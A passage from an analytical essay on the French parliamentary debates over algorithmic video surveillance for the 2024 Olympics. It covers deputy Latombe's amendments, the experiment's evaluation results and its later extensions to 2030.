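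Vuilletet objected that the committee had no legal basis and that recognising it would blur the roles of the existing authorities. Gosselin found it odd to write such a body into law but praised its work. The Law Committee rejected the amendment. Vuilletet had consulted the ethics committee's president, Christian Vigouroux, who later chaired the evaluation of the experiment. Some of the experience that Latombe valued therefore reached the scheme, but an evaluation could not replace a local body that residents could turn to during the Games.

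### Suppliers and commercial interests

On 8 March Latombe promised amendments to bar foreign companies not subject to the GDPR or French law from winning public contracts. He wanted to draft them in the Assembly's cross-party study group on digital sovereignty. When the National Rally proposed steering purchases towards a French company, he replied that European law made it wiser to say French or European.

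The result was amendment no. 757. Aurélien Lopez-Liguori, the National Rally deputy who chaired the study group, presented it, and Latombe co-signed it with Christophe Naegelen of LIOT and another National Rally deputy. It relied on SecNumCloud, an ANSSI security standard for cloud providers meant partly to protect data from foreign laws. Latombe said that software suppliers should be beyond the reach of extraterritorial legislation, whether American, Chinese, Israeli or other. This concern was more realistic than the one he had raised in committee. A company handling images in France for the French state must follow European data rules wherever it is based, but its home country may also order it to hand over data.

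A few minutes earlier, the chamber had rejected a simpler LIOT amendment requiring any private supplier to be located in the EU. Houlié had opposed that amendment but left no. 757 to the chamber's judgment, although his committee had been against it. Deputies adopted Bothorel's sub-amendment by 47 votes to 4 and then adopted no. 757.

Iordanoff said that the best guarantee of sovereignty was to have no algorithmic surveillance. He was more indignant about who had signed the amendment. Latombe had just welcomed its cross-party character, and Iordanoff asked him if he was not ashamed to write a text with the far right while accepting nothing from the left. Erwan Balanant, from Latombe's group, defended the study groups but admitted that he too had hesitated before voting.

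The final law gives priority to companies that meet ANSSI's rules. This is weaker than what Latombe had promised, because a company without priority can still win if no company with priority bids.

Latombe also succeeded in loosening a rule for suppliers. The Senate had required outside developers to declare their interests, to prevent conflicts of interest. Latombe argued in no. 399 that this would keep large French digital services companies such as Atos, which he called the most virtuous, from bidding. He did not explain why a declaration would have that effect. Houlié and Darmanin opposed abolishing the requirement but did not resist no. 400, which the chamber adopted. Regol complained that deputies had just relaxed the checks on companies that would handle highly sensitive data.

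She had already accused Latombe of being too close to the industry. In committee on 8 March, she alleged that he had said at the security trade fair Expoprotection a few months earlier that companies must be able to sell products as quickly as possible. She said he had promised the manufacturers an effective and rapid scheme, and that the video had since disappeared from YouTube. She called this a "collusion of interests". Thomas Rudigoz of Renaissance found the attack excessive. He said Latombe was a recognised expert and had every right to attend a trade fair, as a deputy from La France insoumise had done in Lille. The minutes record no reply from Latombe to this charge.

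He did answer a related one. During the argument over code, he had said that if Google had to open its code, the code would be worth nothing. Bernalicis exclaimed that it was about money after all, and Latombe replied that it was about effective checks. When Regol repeated his remark as an admission that Google would no longer earn anything, he denied having said it, though her version was close to his words. She was less fair later, when she told the chamber that, according to Latombe, the data would be of no interest if companies could not make money from them. He had been talking about code.

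In committee, Regol produced no evidence for the trade-fair quotation. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that Latombe wanted French companies to have products on the market soon, and he supported those companies openly in the chamber. Collusion would require some benefit or hidden tie, and she named neither. Her criticism is stronger against no. 400, where Latombe asked for lighter disclosure on behalf of the companies that stood to win the contracts.

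## How long the experiment should last and what it showed

The bill that reached the Assembly let the experiment run until 30 June 2025, more than nine months after the Paralympics closed. Hardly anyone on the Law Committee defended that date on 8 March 2023. The Socialists and Xavier Breton wanted the experiment to stop on 8 September 2024, the day of the closing ceremony. Jordan Guitton of the National Rally wanted it to end a week after that, and LIOT and the Ecologists proposed 30 September. Rapporteur Vuilletet and Rudigoz of Renaissance chose 31 December 2024. Philippe Pradal of Horizons preferred to keep June 2025 because he doubted the evaluation could be ready by December.

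Latombe had already said that morning that the need to continue the experiment until June 2025 had perhaps not been established. He then defended two amendments that his Democrat colleague Jean-Pierre Cubertafon had tabled.

### CL420, CL421 and the final dates

*Amendement n° CL420*, by Mandon and fellow deputies, moved the end of the experiment to 31 December 2024 and set the same date for the evaluation report. It also replaced "before" with "after" in the sentence about the report, so that the evaluation would follow the experiment. The fallback, *Amendement n° CL421*, did the same with 31 March 2025. In the written reasons for CL420, the deputies argued that parliament had a constitutional duty to define the length of an experiment precisely. They accepted starting the experiment several months before the Games but questioned continuing it for several months afterwards.

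The committee adopted the identical amendments from Rudigoz and Vuilletet, and both texts Latombe had defended fell without a vote. He lost little on the end date, since the majority's amendments set the same date as CL420.

The joint committee changed that date too. The Senate had voted for 30 June 2025 and the Assembly for 31 December 2024, and the committee settled on 31 March 2025, according to its report, published by the Assemblée nationale. This was the date in CL421, but it is also the midpoint between the two chambers' positions, which is enough to explain the choice. The Assembly approved the compromise text of the whole bill by 244 votes to 57, with 21 abstentions, according to Datan's *Législature 16* (2023).

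The evaluation, however, was still due by 31 December 2024, three months before the experiment ended. Latombe had wanted it afterwards. Breton had made a similar point in committee, saying that one cannot learn the lessons of an experiment until it is over. The earlier deadline had the practical advantage that parliament could read the report before deciding whether to let the experiment lapse, but the evaluators could not cover the last three months.

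### Why Latombe wanted more than the Games

Latombe told the committee that the word "experiment" might frighten people, but that the idea was to train the algorithms before the Games and check that they were fit for purpose. According to the Assemblée nationale, he named the Rugby World Cup in autumn 2023 and the Paris triathlon as occasions to do this. The triathlon, like the opening ceremony, would take place along the Seine.

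He used the same argument against amendments that would have confined the software to Olympic events, or to sport. During the Games, he said, the park at La Villette would hold a fan zone full of families, much like an open-air concert, and the software could learn there too. He said data from such places would help to eliminate background noise, and the operators would know which camera filmed what. Sandra Regol had asked whether drones with the software would fly over the Techno Parade or the Pride march. Latombe replied that there was no question of monitoring Pride, and that specific decrees would govern each experiment. But the law provides for a single decree and leaves each event to a prefect's order. It does not exclude a Pride march that a prefect classes as festive and exposed to a serious risk.

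Vuilletet had a different reason for including cultural events. He said that terrorists were not fools and would look elsewhere if they could not strike an Olympic stadium. This is the stronger argument for a wide scope, because it does not depend on whether the software still needs trial runs.

Training only justifies starting the experiment early. To justify continuing it in the months after the Games, Latombe relied on the evaluation. He said the CNIL had to give an opinion on it, and that the checks the CNIL carried out during the Games would feed into the report. But the CNIL could write up those checks with the software switched off, so his reason supports a later deadline for the report but hardly supports leaving the system running until then.

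The early start did not happen as he had described it. The triathlon took place in mid-August 2023, but the government did not issue the decree until 28 August, eleven days before the Rugby World Cup opened. Vuilletet had correctly warned the committee that the tools would probably not be available before the end of that tournament, because the state still had to run its tenders and have the software developed. The authorities tested the software at Depeche Mode concerts in March 2024 and first used it live in April, around a Paris Saint-Germain match and a Black Eyed Peas concert. This was about three months before the opening ceremony.

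Prefects then used the power widely for events other than the Games. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), a campaigning account, lists Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain matches among the events judged risky enough to qualify. The Taylor Swift concerts in May 2024 fit Latombe's case for rehearsals, but the music awards came after the Games and so could not have served as one.

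### What the evaluation found

The evaluation committee's report became public in January 2025. The police prefecture, the SNCF and the RATP had used software from the French company Wintics in and around Paris. The committee found that the software performed unevenly, with results varying by operator, type of event, setting, and the quality and position of the cameras.

The software did best at detecting people who entered a forbidden area, particularly in enclosed spaces such as metro corridors. This is easier than most of the other tasks, since an operator can draw a line on the image and ask for an alert when someone crosses it.

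The software gave mixed results on crowd density because it had difficulty counting when very many people were in view. That is a serious weakness in a tool meant to prevent crushes, because people block one another from the camera's view just when the crowd is most dangerous. Crowd movements were even harder to define and detect.

Abandoned objects were among the disappointments. Of some 270 alerts at the SNCF, more than 60% were false, and only about 20 were relevant.

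Latombe had been confident about crowds and luggage and unsure only about the rest, but those two examples proved difficult, and the clearest success was an event he had not discussed. He had also cited airports and amusement parks in Europe as proof that software could recognise the risk in a queue or a gathering crowd. Those places usually control their lighting, entrances and camera angles, so software that succeeds there may not work as well in a street or an old railway station.

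A trial on the London Underground would have been a better comparison. It ran for a year from October 2022 at Willesden Green station and was initially meant to detect fare evasion. Assaults were hard to detect, and several times a passenger set off the alert just by raising an arm. Police officers also showed weapons to the station's cameras outside opening hours so that the software could learn to recognise them. The trial supports Latombe's view that such systems need training on site, but not his confidence in the results.

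Software that detects abandoned bags well in the laboratory can still do poorly in a station, because truly abandoned bags are rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that cameras film 20,000 bags in a day, ten of them abandoned. The software finds nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in 500 of the rest. It will still produce about 40 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in five will be genuine. An operator could reasonably stop looking at the alerts, even though an engineer could fairly call the software accurate.

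The SNCF figures count only what the software flagged, so they don't show how many abandoned bags it missed. They also don't discredit the particular method Latombe had described, unless the Wintics product used it. But after the trial it was hard to maintain, as he had, that the software was unquestionably useful for detecting abandoned luggage.

### "Heads I win, tails you lose"

The opposition had predicted in 2023 that the results would make little difference. Breton proposed writing into the bill that the experiment could not prejudge a permanent scheme. Vuilletet answered that nothing would be automatic and that the evaluation would come first, and Breton withdrew the amendment. Ugo Bernalicis said everyone knew that the government would credit the software if the Games went well and would say there had not been enough cameras if something went wrong.

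Bernalicis cited the precedent of the "black boxes" that an anti-terrorism law had introduced to analyse internet connection data. That law also had a review date. He said that the boxes had achieved none of their operational aims, but that parliament had then removed the time limit and expanded the data they could collect.

He returned to the subject in the chamber on 23 March, when his colleague Léo Walter proposed a firm limit of 1 January 2025. Houlié said the amendment was unnecessary because the experiment would end on 31 December 2024. Bernalicis replied that this did not rule out continuing it the next day. He recalled the trial of police body cameras, for which the government had promised an evaluation. He said it had produced a document of about ten pages that contained nothing, then extended the cameras to everyone because of reports that they worked. The minutes of the Assemblée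 nationale record that Latombe applauded at this point.

The applause is a small detail, but it came from a supporter of the article and fits his insistence in committee that the evaluation should draw on the CNIL's checks. It does not mean he shared the prediction about renewal that Bernalicis had made just before.

Houlié said he was surprised by such a complete lack of confidence in parliament's ability to evaluate the scheme and decide for itself. Deputies rejected Walter's amendment.

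### From 2025 to 2030

The government first tried to prolong the experiment through a bill on security in public transport, to which parliament added an extension to 2027. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension on procedural grounds. Under Article 45 of the Constitution, an amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill as introduced, and the Council found none. La Quadrature du Net (2025) later cited the ruling in a submission against another security law.

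The decision therefore settled nothing about privacy or whether the software worked. But it had a practical effect, because the experiment had expired on 31 March and no other law covered this use. In a case about cameras at school entrances, the Conseil d’État’s *Nice* ruling confirmed that existing legislation allowed the cameras but did not allow a town to run software that systematically and automatically analysed images of public places.

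The next attempt to extend the experiment was in the bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which the French Alps will host. The extension was now an article of the bill, Article 35, so the objection that had defeated the transport amendment did not arise. In December 2025 the Socialists proposed deleting the article in *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), but the Law Committee refused.

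According to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy who had held hearings on the bill told that committee that the Paris experiment had been too short and that it would be useful to continue it to assess the technology fully. The deputy pointed out that the extension would end before the 2030 Games began, and added that an experiment should not go on forever and that parliament would have to evaluate it.

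The complaint that the trial was too short has some merit. The software had run live for less than a year, and its suppliers had had far less practice before the Games than Latombe expected. More time could improve the counting of crowds or the recognition of bags. But the same argument could justify continuing whatever the results, since good results would favour keeping the software and bad ones could be taken to show that it needs more time. A second trial would therefore need a target set beforehand, such as a maximum share of false alerts, and an agreement to stop if the software missed it.

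The Assembly adopted the final text on 3 February 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Projet de loi relatif à l’organisation des jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques*, 2026). The experiment could now run until 31 December 2027.

Within months the government sought to prolong the experiment and widen its scope. It did so in Article 19 of its next bill, known as RIPOST from the initials of its title, which dealt with public disorder, including illegal raves and urban motorbike stunts. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) records that senators debated the article on 20 May. A separate bill to make algorithmic video surveillance general had reached the Senate on 12 May, and the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026) page lists it as awaiting committee work.

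In the Assembly, the Law Committee deleted Article 19 by adopting a Socialist group amendment dated 18 June, *Amendement n° CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026), which cited the evaluation. One signatory, Houlié, had told the opposition three years earlier to trust parliament to judge the results. He had since left the presidential majority and now used those results to argue for stopping the experiment.

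The government restored the article in the Assemblée nationale with amendment no. 907, which moved the end of the experiment from 2027 to 31 December 2030. The amendment also required an authorisation to be suspended as soon as its conditions are no longer met, which brings the wording closer to the Constitutional Council's reservation on the 2023 law. The Socialists and the Ecologists tried to keep the earlier date, the Socialists through *Sous-amendement n° 1091*. For the Ecologists, Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues wrote that no evaluation had convincingly demonstrated the software's effectiveness.

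Parliament adopted the law in July 2026 and the Constitutional Council upheld most of it on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 19 of the bill became Article 50 of the law, and the experiment now runs until the later date, the end of 2030. It will therefore cover the Winter Games. The previous extension was linked to those Games but would have expired before they began.

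The change in scope matters at least as much as the date. La Quadrature du Net explains that the 2023 law tied the software to particular events, but prefects may now also authorise it around buildings and places open to the public that are especially exposed, permanently or in exceptional circumstances, to terrorism or serious violence. A ministerial order will list these sites. An authorisation can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew it for as long as the threat persists. A station permanently at risk could therefore be under continuous surveillance until 2030. La Quadrature also asks whether the evaluation committee will continue its work.

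In February 2026 the Assemblée nationale passed the *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l’utilisation par les commerçants* (2026), which would expand algorithmic video surveillance to shops in a separate experiment lasting until 31 December 2027. When the bill's progress slowed, the Renaissance deputy Paul Midy tried to move its content into the RIPOST bill, but the joint committee removed it.

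Bernalicis's forecast has held up well so far. The scheme continued past its first end date despite a critical evaluation, and its supporters treated the weak results as a reason for more time. He was wrong, however, to tell the committee that the government would go on to add facial recognition or biometrics. Houlié's reply was procedurally correct, since each extension needed a new vote and deputies on the Law Committee did use the evaluation to reject one. But the Constitutional Council had said that parliament must weigh the results before making the scheme permanent, and the government has postponed that assessment by calling each renewal an experiment.

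One cannot tell from Latombe's 2023 amendments how he voted on these extensions, but the reasons he gave then do not support an extension to 2030. He had asked for time to train the software before the Paris Games and to gather the CNIL's findings afterwards. Neither purpose requires the software to operate around permanently listed buildings six years later.
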